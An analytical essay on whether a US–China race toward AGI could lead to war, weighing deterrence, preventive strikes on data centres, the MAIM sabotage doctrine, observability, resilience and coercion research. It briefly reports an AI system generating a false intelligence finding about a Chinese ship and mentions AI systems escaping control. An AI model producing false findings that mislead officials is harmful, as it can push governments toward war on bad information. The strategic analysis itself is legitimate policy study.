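Mueller argues that an AI race leads to war only if it gives leaders a motive to use force and deterrence fails, so that they decide force is worth the risks. He thinks people who write about AI and war concentrate on the motive and neglect whether leaders would decide to act on it. States have always had motives to attack each other, but wars between them are rare. He sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well for disputes about AI "unless leaders believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous".

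Fearon therefore gives more weight to what leaders believe than to how close AGI really is or what it could do. He lists four powers that enthusiasts expect from AGI: weapons that nobody can defend against, defences that can stop a nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate another country's politics. He doubts the first two, but his doubts would not prevent a war if the rival's leaders had never heard of them or didn't accept them. *Against racing to AGI* similarly ties the incentive for war to the belief that AGI would give a decisive strategic advantage. It also argues that this belief may be mistaken even about a country that controls its AGI, because misuse and other catastrophes would still threaten that country and limit how it could use the technology.

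China's leaders may not share the belief at present. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of how states might deter each other from building superintelligence, expects China to follow American AI closely and to have spies good enough to do so. But it also says that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that scaling up language models will lead to superintelligence. If China's leaders share that doubt, what their spies learn about American data centres would not alarm them.

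This doubt reduces the danger of war for now, but Chinese leaders could change their minds suddenly. If they lost their doubts only once American systems were visibly improving themselves, they would have much less time to negotiate or catch up. Clark, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, sees a dilemma for anyone advising a government, because policymakers who understand what powerful AI could do are more likely to consider attacking to stop it, yet keeping them uninformed seems crazy. Mueller advises a country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential when its rival is already insecure. He admits that Washington has little control over this, because companies seeking investment have strong incentives to make large claims.

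Leaders could also act on false evidence. In September 2026 CNN reported that an AI system had generated a false intelligence finding about a Chinese ship. Rendall and colleagues worry that officials in a crisis could face huge amounts of AI-generated data with little time to check it. They add that a secret cyberattack might impair one country's forces without its knowledge. Both countries could then enter a war expecting to win.

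### A long wait or a fast race

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in *Racing Toward Clarity* (2025) that the dangerous period is the approach to AGI, when nobody can tell what capabilities others have. She draws on Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. The dilemma is worst when observers can't distinguish defence from preparation for attack, and AI makes the two especially hard to tell apart. Kreps compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

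Kreps concludes that moving quickly to AGI could be safer than a long wait, provided that states can observe each other's progress. AGI might help them avoid wars by simulating a crisis and showing each government how the other would probably interpret its actions. Governments and companies could run separate simulators that follow shared protocols, so nobody would have to hand over secret systems. Kreps acknowledges that a country that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage. She therefore proposes that countries open up in small steps that others can verify, for example by monitoring energy use and auditing hardware.

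Brundage thinks the speed of an AI race is itself a danger. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and strategic thinking, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks or months. He expects states to make worst-case assumptions about each other's progress. If one state believed another was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent, it could come under overwhelming pressure to strike first, even on incomplete information. He calls this preemptive war, but it is closer to preventive war. A fast race would also give each side less time to check whether its fears were justified.

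He describes another kind of war that nobody would choose. In the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading made prices collapse within minutes. In a "flash war", automated military systems would respond to each other faster than people could follow, and serious fighting would break out before anyone could stop it. A hotline between presidents would be too slow to help. Mueller assumes that wars don't start by accident, and says the historical evidence for this is strong. But that evidence comes from wars in which people gave the orders, so we can infer little from it about forces that can fire without waiting for orders. The question of who attacked first might then have no useful answer, since each side's records could show its machines responding to the other's.

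The RAND volume that contains all three chapters presents speed as a dilemma, since Kreps sees speed and openness as a remedy for ambiguity, while Brundage sees speed as a risk. But AI development can be fast without being open. Kreps's argument depends mostly on openness, which a race discourages, as the volume also suggests. Observers of a fast, secret race would face both the ambiguity that concerns Kreps and the risks of speed that concern Brundage.

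The two also assume very different timetables. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would make the ambiguous period long. Brundage expects computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress in 2026 has been much closer to Brundage's forecast, so the ambiguous period now looks more likely to be short, with capabilities changing faster than governments can assess them.

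### The Cuban missile crisis as a guide

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, take seriously the possibility that nobody would attack. They cite doubts about superintelligence and the difficulty of destroying a rival's programme. They also point out that the decision to attack would look strange, because a government would be risking nuclear war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that appears harmless. Training an AI model kills nobody, and the same model may be designing medicines. They also think China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence.

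They reply by citing the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles removed. They think a country would be most likely to take a similar risk if it were clear that a rival's best AI systems were going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI.

The Cuban missile crisis supports Burdette and Demelash on the willingness to take risks. The United States risked war over Soviet missiles that would not have let Moscow dominate it, so a threat of permanent subordination should seem to the people facing it to justify even more risk. The United States also had many times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, which fits Burdette and Demelash's view that the main concern is the state defending an advantage.

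The Cuban missile crisis gives less support to the prediction that a threatened country would actually attack. President Kennedy had photographs of the missile sites and several advisers who wanted to bomb them, but he chose a naval blockade, and the two governments settled the crisis with a bargain that included removing American missiles from Turkey. An invasion would have been even more dangerous than he knew, because Soviet troops on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons. Both sides could see whether the missiles had gone, whereas a country that promised to stop an intelligence explosion could not prove it had done so by visibly removing equipment.

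The meaning of "evident" is also unclear. Rendall and colleagues themselves say that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that intelligence about another country's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is "no obvious threshold" for launching an attack. Without one, a cautious government might keep waiting for better proof, while a frightened one might attack early because it couldn't tell when its last chance would be.

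### Four phases of the race

A state's reasons to attack would change as the race went on. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Washington think tank CNAS, divides the race between the United States and China into four phases. At first both are pursuing AGI, then one is about to achieve it, then only one has it, and finally both have it. Combining these phases with Burdette and Demelash's variables suggests who would have the most reason to attack in each.

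| Phase | State with most reason to attack |
|---|---|
| Both pursuing AGI | Probably neither, while each still hopes to win |
| One on the cusp | The other, to prevent a monopoly |
| One has AGI | The holder if its lead is shrinking; the other if it is growing |
| Both have AGI | Whichever expects the other to pull ahead |

Stokes warns that the phases could blur together in practice if nobody can observe AGI's arrival or say exactly when it happened. One government might then think it was defending a monopoly on AGI while the other thought that both had it.

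Stokes thinks that if China made a surprise breakthrough and came close to AGI first, the United States should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. The strikes could be preventive, carried out before China had AGI. In this scenario, the trailing side attacks to prevent a monopoly, the opposite of the case that Burdette and Demelash think more likely. But like most states that have attacked nuclear programmes in peacetime, the attacker would still be militarily powerful rather than weak and desperate.

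His formal recommendations are more restrained and do not include a policy of striking. He wants US officials to run an exercise to test when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to build a technically sophisticated way of tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. He also wants the United States to discuss AGI with allies and China through diplomatic channels. He thinks the United States should be ready to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. This mirrors the fast-follower strategy that Mueller imagines for China, and it gives the losing side an alternative to bombing.

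Stokes also doubts that AGI would turn into dominance automatically. The country that had it would still need to make it useful for specific tasks at an acceptable cost, and sometimes this might prove unworkable. Mueller similarly assumes that major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to adopt it widely. Slow adoption would give a rival time to respond without fighting. At first, the only country with AGI would also not be much stronger than before, so a rival that did want to attack would still have a chance.

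American and Chinese leaders discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The channel could help if one country misreads the other's progress, but it would help much less if both correctly saw that one was pulling ahead.

### Rehearsing the decision

RAND has run exercises called *Day After AGI* to find out how American officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how each exercise confronts participants with an acute crisis for American national or economic security that is also a sign that AI is about to transform the world. A simulated National Security Advisor leads them in working out what the crisis means and how to prepare for it.

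In *Two Moonshots*, a scenario covered in their report, participants who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured more aggressive responses. This agrees with Mueller and with Burdette and Demelash, since people facing the same crisis recommended different responses depending on what they believed about the technology. The support is modest, because people already inclined towards aggressive policies might also be more likely to believe in a first-mover advantage.

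Participants in *Robot Insurgency*, a scenario in a companion report by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), emphasised how much depended on preparation before the crisis. They wanted the ability to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan. Rapid analysis could prevent a war as well as help to fight one, because a government that can't tell who or what is attacking it may blame the wrong country.

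Exercises like these can show which arguments persuade people and which preparations participants wish they had made, but they can't establish how likely a war is. The designers choose the crisis, and participants who have accepted that AGI is near may skip doubts that a real cabinet would debate for weeks. Participants also don't face the consequences of a wrong decision. Discussions that rehearse only the American side reveal little about how leaders in Beijing would behave, and who attacks first depends on the choices of both governments.

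Others share the participants' interest in resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should prioritise avoiding disaster on the way to AGI over winning the race or slowing it down. They propose making the AI industry harder to cripple and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons. Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersing computing across hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that no small group of buildings is worth attacking. In the calculation above, this lowers $s$, the chance that an attack works, for a rival of either kind.

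Resilience is expensive, and companies in a race may resist anything that slows them down. It also takes years to build, and a rival that saw the work under way might decide to attack before it was finished. Mueller identifies a more basic problem, which is that resilience conflicts with reassuring the rival. A leader that protects its data centres perfectly removes its rival's best means of stopping it, so a leader that wants to reassure its rival might deliberately leave its data centres exposed.

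## Whether threats of sabotage would deter a bid for dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that rivals will respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, and that a state expecting this will not make the bid. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). A leader that left its data centres exposed to such sabotage would be doing roughly what they recommend.

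Rivals would have a reason to sabotage a superintelligence project whether or not it went well, because its makers could dominate everyone else if they kept control of the superintelligence and would endanger everyone if they lost it. The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats to things unrelated to AI. The target could back down at any step.

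Hendrycks and his co-authors claimed that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They were more cautious in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they expected that it "will become the default regime". The cautious version fits the evidence better. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, meant to stop AI progress.

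It is also unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation, as Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A defender replying below their article says it is both. On this view, states can already watch and cripple each other's largest AI projects and have reasons to, and they should keep it that way as projects become easier to hide or protect. This explains some odd-looking advice, such as building data centres far from cities and not fortifying them so heavily that rivals panic.

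A threat of sabotage can deter the leader only if the leader knows which actions would trigger it and the rival would notice those actions in time. The sabotage has to work, and the leader has to believe that the rival would order it. The sabotage also has to stop short of general war, because a threat to start one is hard to believe and disastrous to carry out.

### Drawing the line

Hendrycks's main candidate for a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs carry out AI research with no human researchers involved. Abecassis thinks this is far too late, because by then a leader might be close to having a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. He also expects AI's contribution to research to grow smoothly, so a leader could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. A model that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research,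 even if nobody intended it. Developers can also improve a finished model in ways they didn't foresee, so a single inspection reveals little about what the model will eventually be able to do.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. In a similar example from Delaney's IAPS analysis, Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its drones must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but the uncertainty still restrains it.

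These examples show that vague threats can deter, but they concern distinct events that both sides can see, such as a blackout or a drone crossing a border. A gradual change in who does the research inside a company is much harder for a government to identify.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that rivals can use mild sabotage to warn a leader that it has gone too far. They also say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. It would be hard to have both advantages at once, because an unexplained fault in a data centre gives the leader very little information about what a foreign government will tolerate.

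Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Governments could see these more easily and would have longer to respond. But such a line would delay many of AI's benefits, and the United States and China have already built much of what it might forbid.

### Noticing in time

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) focuses on whether governments could detect a bid for dominance. They can track chips, computing power and data centres, but progress may come from better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations admitted they were surprised.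 A government that watched only hardware could miss a real bid, or mistake a stockpile of chips for one when the owner was planning a national cloud computing service.

False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose that in any year there is a 5% chance that a rival is making a bid, and that analysts spot 90% of bids but also raise the alarm in 10% of the years without one. Each year, the chance of a correct alarm is then 4.5% and of a false one 9.5%, so about two alarms in three are false. Better analysts would help, but a state that hid its progress would make their job harder.

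Whether the threat deters also depends on how fast AI advances. Arnold doubts that spies and inspectors could keep up with a takeoff lasting hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, recursive self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence. Delaney points out that the threat works best at intermediate speeds. If progress is too fast, the rival notices too late. If it is too slow, the leader may never gain a decisive lead, so sabotage would be unnecessary.

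Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because the rival is threatening to punish something it cannot observe until the threat has worked. The rival could avoid this problem by threatening other assets, which Abecassis compares to blackmail. Ordinary spying would be a less drastic way to begin, but spies with enough access to watch a project may also be able to steal from it. The defender replying to Wildeford and Delaney counts such theft as a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries.

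Hendrycks and Khoja's general answer is that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that a frightened government could misread its rival even without such a doctrine. But a government that has announced it will attack on certain signs, and has prepared to do so, will find it harder to ignore a doubtful one. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, foresee "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

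### Whether sabotage would work

AI projects now look vulnerable to sabotage. They need billions of dollars of hardware, housed in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most laboratories is lax and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on research.

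Abecassis accepts that sabotage could hurt a project but doubts it could do more than delay it. Developers who discover damage can return to an earlier saved version of their model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In two war games, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the teams playing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other, and both carried on at a slower pace. He had not yet seen sabotage halt AI development in a game, though he admits his sample is small.

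RAND's theoretical paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation between the United States and China would bring the most economic growth, but in a single round of the game each chooses sabotage. Later versions add repeated rounds, possible preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons". In the single round, as in the war games, the players actually carry out sabotage, which they would not need to do if the threat of it had worked as a deterrent.

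A threat only to delay a leader's programme is a weak deterrent. Rehman and colleagues point out that the leader loses its programme either way, by giving it up if it obeys or through sabotage if it doesn't. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the leader may as well defy the threat.

Some invented numbers show how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Let a completed project be worth 100 to the leader and the attempt cost 10, and let $s$ be the chance that sabotage stops the project for good. The attempt pays if

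$$100(1-s) > 10$$

so the sabotage must succeed more than 90% of the time to deter it. If the rival also inflicts damage worth 40 on other things the leader values, the right-hand side rises to 50 and a success rate just above 50% is enough. A rival with unreliable sabotage therefore has a reason to threaten wider harm. Abecassis describes this as a move from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment, with a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

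Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a leader determined to press on. The leader would have to divert resources to protecting its project, and might avoid the riskiest methods, such as a recursion. If it refused inspections and continued despite several rounds of sabotage, its rivals would at least know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja don't say what these steps would be, but most of the options left after lesser forms of sabotage had failed would look like war.

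### Willingness to attack

Wildeford and Delaney think the leading state might deter its rival from sabotage. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China could risk a nuclear war by disabling American data centres. China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to show that vague red lines work. If it has deterred attacks on the power grid, it might also deter attacks on data centres.

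Firing missiles at a data centre in peacetime would also break strong expectations about how states behave, because training an AI model is normal business. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change once officials understand what is at stake, much as they did for nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They argue that pursuing total dominance is the real aggression and could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. That argument might persuade the saboteur's own citizens and allies but is unlikely to persuade the country under attack, and a conflict is especially hard to stop when both sides consider themselves the defender.

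In the IAPS analysis, Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps and estimates each. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he estimates a 60% chance that it will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months. If that happens, he estimates a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%.

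The same figures imply a chance of about 17% ($0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$) that China attacks and the United States does not back down, though Delaney doesn't dwell on this. The United States might respond only by moving its work to better-protected sites, but this is the situation in which general war is most likely. On these rough estimates, that situation is not much less likely than MAIM working as intended.

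The United States might give way to China's threats because its public has little interest in world dominance and a strong interest in avoiding nuclear war, and because China might offer to slow its own programme in return. But giving way could look weak at home, and China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. Delaney thinks escalating step by step would show that this one was serious.

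Deterrence is safer while threats milder than missile strikes still work. *Against racing to AGI*, which favours deterrence over racing partly because deterrence would slow both sides down, warns that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

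### Attacking before instead of after

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, so a country that never launches its missiles has none to fear. Under MAIM the threatened attack comes first, against a project that may not have harmed anyone. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr, argues that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first. MAIM instead requires both sides to remain able to strike first.

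Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference. They call MAIM "preemption", though "prevention" would be more accurate, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In their view, critics who ask whether a saboteur could retaliate after being hit apply the wrong test, because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation.

A threat of sabotage is in one respect more believable than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because the saboteur acts while it can still prevent the loss it fears. A country that has just lost its cities gains nothing by destroying the enemy's, so people have long wondered whether a government would retaliate. But if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, a nuclear-armed rival could protect its independence without sabotage, and much of the case for MAIM disappears.

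The same order of events also means that a rival would enforce its threat by starting a preventive war. A leader that finds foreign agents in its power grid cannot tell whether they are there to enforce a red line or to attack regardless. Obeying may not keep the leader safe, because a rival may never be sure that a secret recursion has stopped, as it can be that missiles have not been launched. The rival could then attack a leader that had done everything it asked, and a leader that expects this has less reason to obey.

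The comparison with Iran, which Hendrycks and Khoja made in September 2025, is also less reassuring than they may have intended. Iran had no nuclear weapons and its enemies were much stronger, yet they went to war with it again within the next nine months. A state that sabotaged the leader in an AI race would probably be attacking a nuclear power.

### Resilience as an alternative

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, the reverse of MAIM. He doesn't expect such promises to be enough by themselves, and the next section considers whether anyone could believe them. He would add better intelligence about AI in other countries and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. His strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, relies mainly on resilience. Governments and companies would disperse and defend their data centres and build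 in spare capacity, and society as a whole would prepare for AI-assisted terrorism, cyberattacks and systems that escape control.

AGI Rideout, the strategy that Frelinger and Mueller proposed in April 2026, also relies on resilience. It is inspired by the developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable. A country that can ride out a nuclear attack does not need to launch at the first alarm. Frelinger and Mueller propose a tougher AI industry and countermeasures that would likewise make a rival's progress less of an emergency. They want to leave future leaders as many options as possible, whatever course AI takes.

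MAIM and these strategies give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Mazarr and *Rideout* both call for protecting them, because an easy target tempts an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a secretive, heavily fortified race would cause panic.

Which advice is better depends on whether a sudden, decisive lead is possible. Mazarr thinks it is not. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. Discoveries would still need years of testing and manufacture before they brought real advantages. On that view, a rival can safely let the leader continue, and resilience removes a temptation to attack. He concedes that a single profound threshold could change everything. If he is wrong about a sudden lead, resilience protects the winner from attack, the one thing that might have stopped it. The speed of AI progress in 2026 counts against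 his longer timetable for AI itself, but less against his point about testing and manufacture.

### What this means for a singleton

If MAIM works, a leader in AI could not form a singleton unilaterally by conquering, coercing or outgrowing the rest of the world, because its rivals would wreck its AI before it was ready. A project that the rivals had joined might still go ahead, since they would have little reason to sabotage something they partly controlled. Accepting MAIM would require the United States to give up the chance to use AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic, and Wildeford and Delaney think it may be unwilling to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can agree on something they can verify.

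A threat of sabotage that fails to deter becomes a cause of war. If the leader thinks the threat is a bluff, it will carry on, and its rival must then either attack or submit to a dominance it had sworn to prevent. A false alarm could also lead the rival to attack when the leader has made no bid for dominance. A threat that is credible at first may not remain so, because MAIM depends on data centres being few, visible and badly protected, and a leader that takes the threat seriously has a strong reason to build more of them, hide them and protect them better. The rival then has a reason to attack early, before its chance of success falls further.

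## Coercion without war and the leader's promise of restraint

A leader strong enough to win a war might get what it wants by coercion instead. It could show its rivals that resistance was hopeless, demand that they give up their AI programmes and nuclear weapons, and offer to treat them decently in return. If they obeyed, a singleton would form without anyone having to die.

Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only on someone who believes he will be safe if he complies. If a gunman threatens to shoot anyone who takes another step, someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Schelling thought such assurances were especially hard to give when the threat demands an action, such as moving back a mile, because the other side has to believe that no demand for a second mile will follow. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion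 and the Credibility of Assurances* that scholars have studied threats at length but mostly neglected the assurances that have to go with them.

A demand for permanent subordination makes this problem about as hard as it can be. The leader would have to keep its promise forever, and the rival would have given up its means of punishing the leader for breaking it.

### How often threats succeed

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) covers 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Political scientists call these compellent threats, while deterrent threats are meant to keep a state from changing things. The target complied in full in 87 cases, or 41%. Two earlier studies of threats meant to deter attacks on other countries found success rates of 50% and 59%, so compelling seems harder than deterring.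 Sechser warns, however, that states may make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

| Threats | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger outspent its target on its military | 163 | 36% |
| Challenger did not outspend its target | 47 | 60% |
| Only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 33 | 18% |
| All other nuclear balances | 177 | 46% |
| Challenger made a show of force | 162 | 50% |
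| Challenger made no show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

Stronger challengers did worse, which is discouraging for a leader hoping to win by intimidation, but these comparisons hold nothing else constant. Strong states may demand more. Targets that are easy to frighten may also give way before anyone makes an explicit threat, so their cases never enter the data. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva objects that the figures, read literally, would make military weakness an asset in coercion. That is a good reason not to treat the figures as evidence of cause and effect, but a weaker objection to the idea that power changes what states demand.

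The demands were also much smaller than permanent subordination. About 59% of the threats concerned territory and 47% concerned a policy (some concerned both), while only 11% sought a change of leaders. Challengers mostly threatened weak countries, and major powers were the targets in only 36 of the 242 pairs of states involved. A leader in AI would demand far more from much stronger states.

The leader could make a show of force, perhaps by switching off a rival's satellites for an hour. Cebul and his co-authors discuss Max Abrahms's finding, from his work on terrorism, that violence which makes a group's threats more believable can also make its promises less believable. A rival that had just lost its satellites would take the leader's threats seriously, but it might trust the leader's promises less after seeing what the leader was willing to do to it.

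### Why strong states meet resistance

One explanation, from Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, is that strong states gamble more. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, and the challenger doesn't know whether its target is tough or timid. The target accepts any demand that leaves it at least what it expects from a war. If each side has an even chance of winning, and war would cost a tough target 0.05 and a timid one 0.15, the tough target will give up as much as 0.55 and the timid one 0.65. The challenger can safely ask for 0.55 or gamble by asking for 0.65. If war would cost the challenger 0.1, it expects only 0.4 from the war that follows a refusal, so the gamble is worthwhile only if it thinks the chance of facing a tough target is below 40%.

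In a second case, the challenger is stronger. It has a 70% chance of winning and war would cost it only 0.04, while the target's costs rise to 0.08 if it is tough and 0.24 if it is timid. The safe demand is now 0.78 and the risky one is 0.94. The risky demand gives the challenger more on average as long as the chance of a tough target is below 57%. A challenger that put that chance at 50% would make the safe demand in the first case, and the target would accept it. In the second case it would make the risky demand and face a 50% chance of war. The added power improves the challenger's average outcome but also makes war more likely.

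The pattern need not continue as the leader grows even stronger. If the leader had a 95% chance of winning and the harm from war were 0.1 even for a tough target, the target would expect to do worse by fighting than by giving up everything in dispute, so it would accept any demand. On these assumptions, targets that resist a strong challenger would give in to an overwhelming one, provided that by giving in they can lose no more than the thing in dispute.

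Targets also consider later demands. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argues that a state that gives in will look weak, so it may fight over something minor to discourage larger demands. A challenger that understood this could ask for less or offer compensation, but strong states tend to underestimate how much they would need to concede.

His example is Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, several islands and a border further from Leningrad, and he did not expect the Finns to resist. They refused, and the war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Finland ceded more territory than Stalin had first demanded, but it remained independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer. A government facing a similar demand would probably remember these four cases, though they are too few to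 prove that resisting is the better choice.

Cebul and his co-authors think the reputation argument is more complicated than it needs to be. In their view, the target refuses because it expects more demands whatever it does, so it gains nothing by giving in. A reputation for toughness is useful only to a state that will bargain again, and a rival that submitted permanently to a singleton might never do so. Reputation would then be a weaker motive for resisting, except perhaps among rivals hoping to encourage others. The expectation of further demands would be a stronger one.

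Giving in can still be sensible. Treisman (2004) argues that the usual presumption against appeasement is far too strong, because a state that fights over everything may have nothing left to defend what matters most. A rival might, for example, accept limits on its chip imports to save its strength for a fight over its independence. After several such concessions, the leader could easily misjudge when the rival would stop conceding.

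### Power weakens promises

Cebul and his co-authors tested their theory on 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Each participant read about an imagined crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over islands that Japan administers. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam over other islands or had since pressed Vietnam for more.

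Chinese superiority raised participants' belief in China's threat by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale and lowered their belief in its assurances by about 0.2. The kept agreement raised belief in the assurances by about 0.35 points, did not change belief in the threat, and made participants about 13% less willing to resist. Superiority also made them less willing to resist on balance, so power helped coercion in this experiment.

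The participants were ordinary citizens imagining a quarrel over small islands, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence of how a government would respond to a demand for its submission. The typical participant thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so superior power could still make the threat much more convincing. Cebul and colleagues note that if a threat is already believable, extra power may do little except undermine the assurance. This would apply to a leader close to dominance, whose threats would already be believable.

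A record of restraint would help the leader make its promise credible, but recent history includes discouraging examples. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003 after receiving assurances that the United States would not seek to remove him, and in 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against his government. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders from Russia and other states. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. A rival asked to disarm would have both cases in mind.

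### Demands that threaten survival

A state might resist an intolerable demand even if it fully believes the leader's promise of restraint. Haun's *Coercion, Survival, and War* examines 30 crises between 1950 and 2011 in which the United States threatened or used force against a much weaker state. The United States chose coercion over outright conquest in 23 of them. The weaker state resisted in about half of those, and about half of the failed attempts ended in war. Haun argues that weak states resist when a demand threatens the survival of the state or its regime, for example by taking part of its homeland or removing its government. Threats are unlikely to persuade a state to accept its own destruction while it can still resist.

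Rulers also have enemies at home, who may take a concession as a sign of weakness. In February 1991 Saddam Hussein was willing to withdraw from Kuwait over three weeks, but President George H. W. Bush gave him 48 hours. Leaving that quickly would have meant abandoning heavy weapons and prepared defences, and Saddam chose to face the ground war instead. The revolts that broke out in Iraq afterwards suggest he had reason to worry about looking beaten.

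The same crisis shows that the side making threats may not want them to work. Before the war, the White House thought the worst outcome would be for Saddam to comply, because his army would then survive to threaten his neighbours again. According to Haun, a state may make a demand it expects to be refused in order to fill the time while its forces assemble and to make the war look like a last resort. A rival that received an ultimatum from a leader in AI would have to consider that the leader might only be waiting for its own weapons to be ready.

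Permanent subordination is the clearest case of a demand that threatens a state's survival, since by definition it ends the state's control of its own affairs. If Haun is right, rivals would refuse it even from a leader they trusted. The commitment problem would matter more for smaller demands, such as a cap on computing power, which a rival could survive if it were sure that nothing worse would follow. Haun treats survival and commitment as competing explanations and prefers the first, but a leader trying to form a singleton would face the survival problem when it made its final demand and the commitment problem at every step before that.

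He concedes that some states have surrendered homeland territory without fighting, as Czechoslovakia did to Germany and the Baltic states did to the Soviet Union. They faced enormous neighbours and had no realistic hope of rescue, so states can submit when they see no way to resist. A nuclear power would be as helpless only if it lost its second-strike capability and knew that it had.

### What nuclear threats have achieved

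No state has ever had the kind of dominance that some people expect from superintelligence, but the United States and the Soviet Union had weapons that could destroy a non-nuclear country in a day. Scholars disagree about how much coercive power this gave them. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, 2013) found in the data on compellent threats that those made by nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those made by other states. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Matthew Kroenig, 2013) found that, in 52 pairings of states in nuclear crises, the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win.

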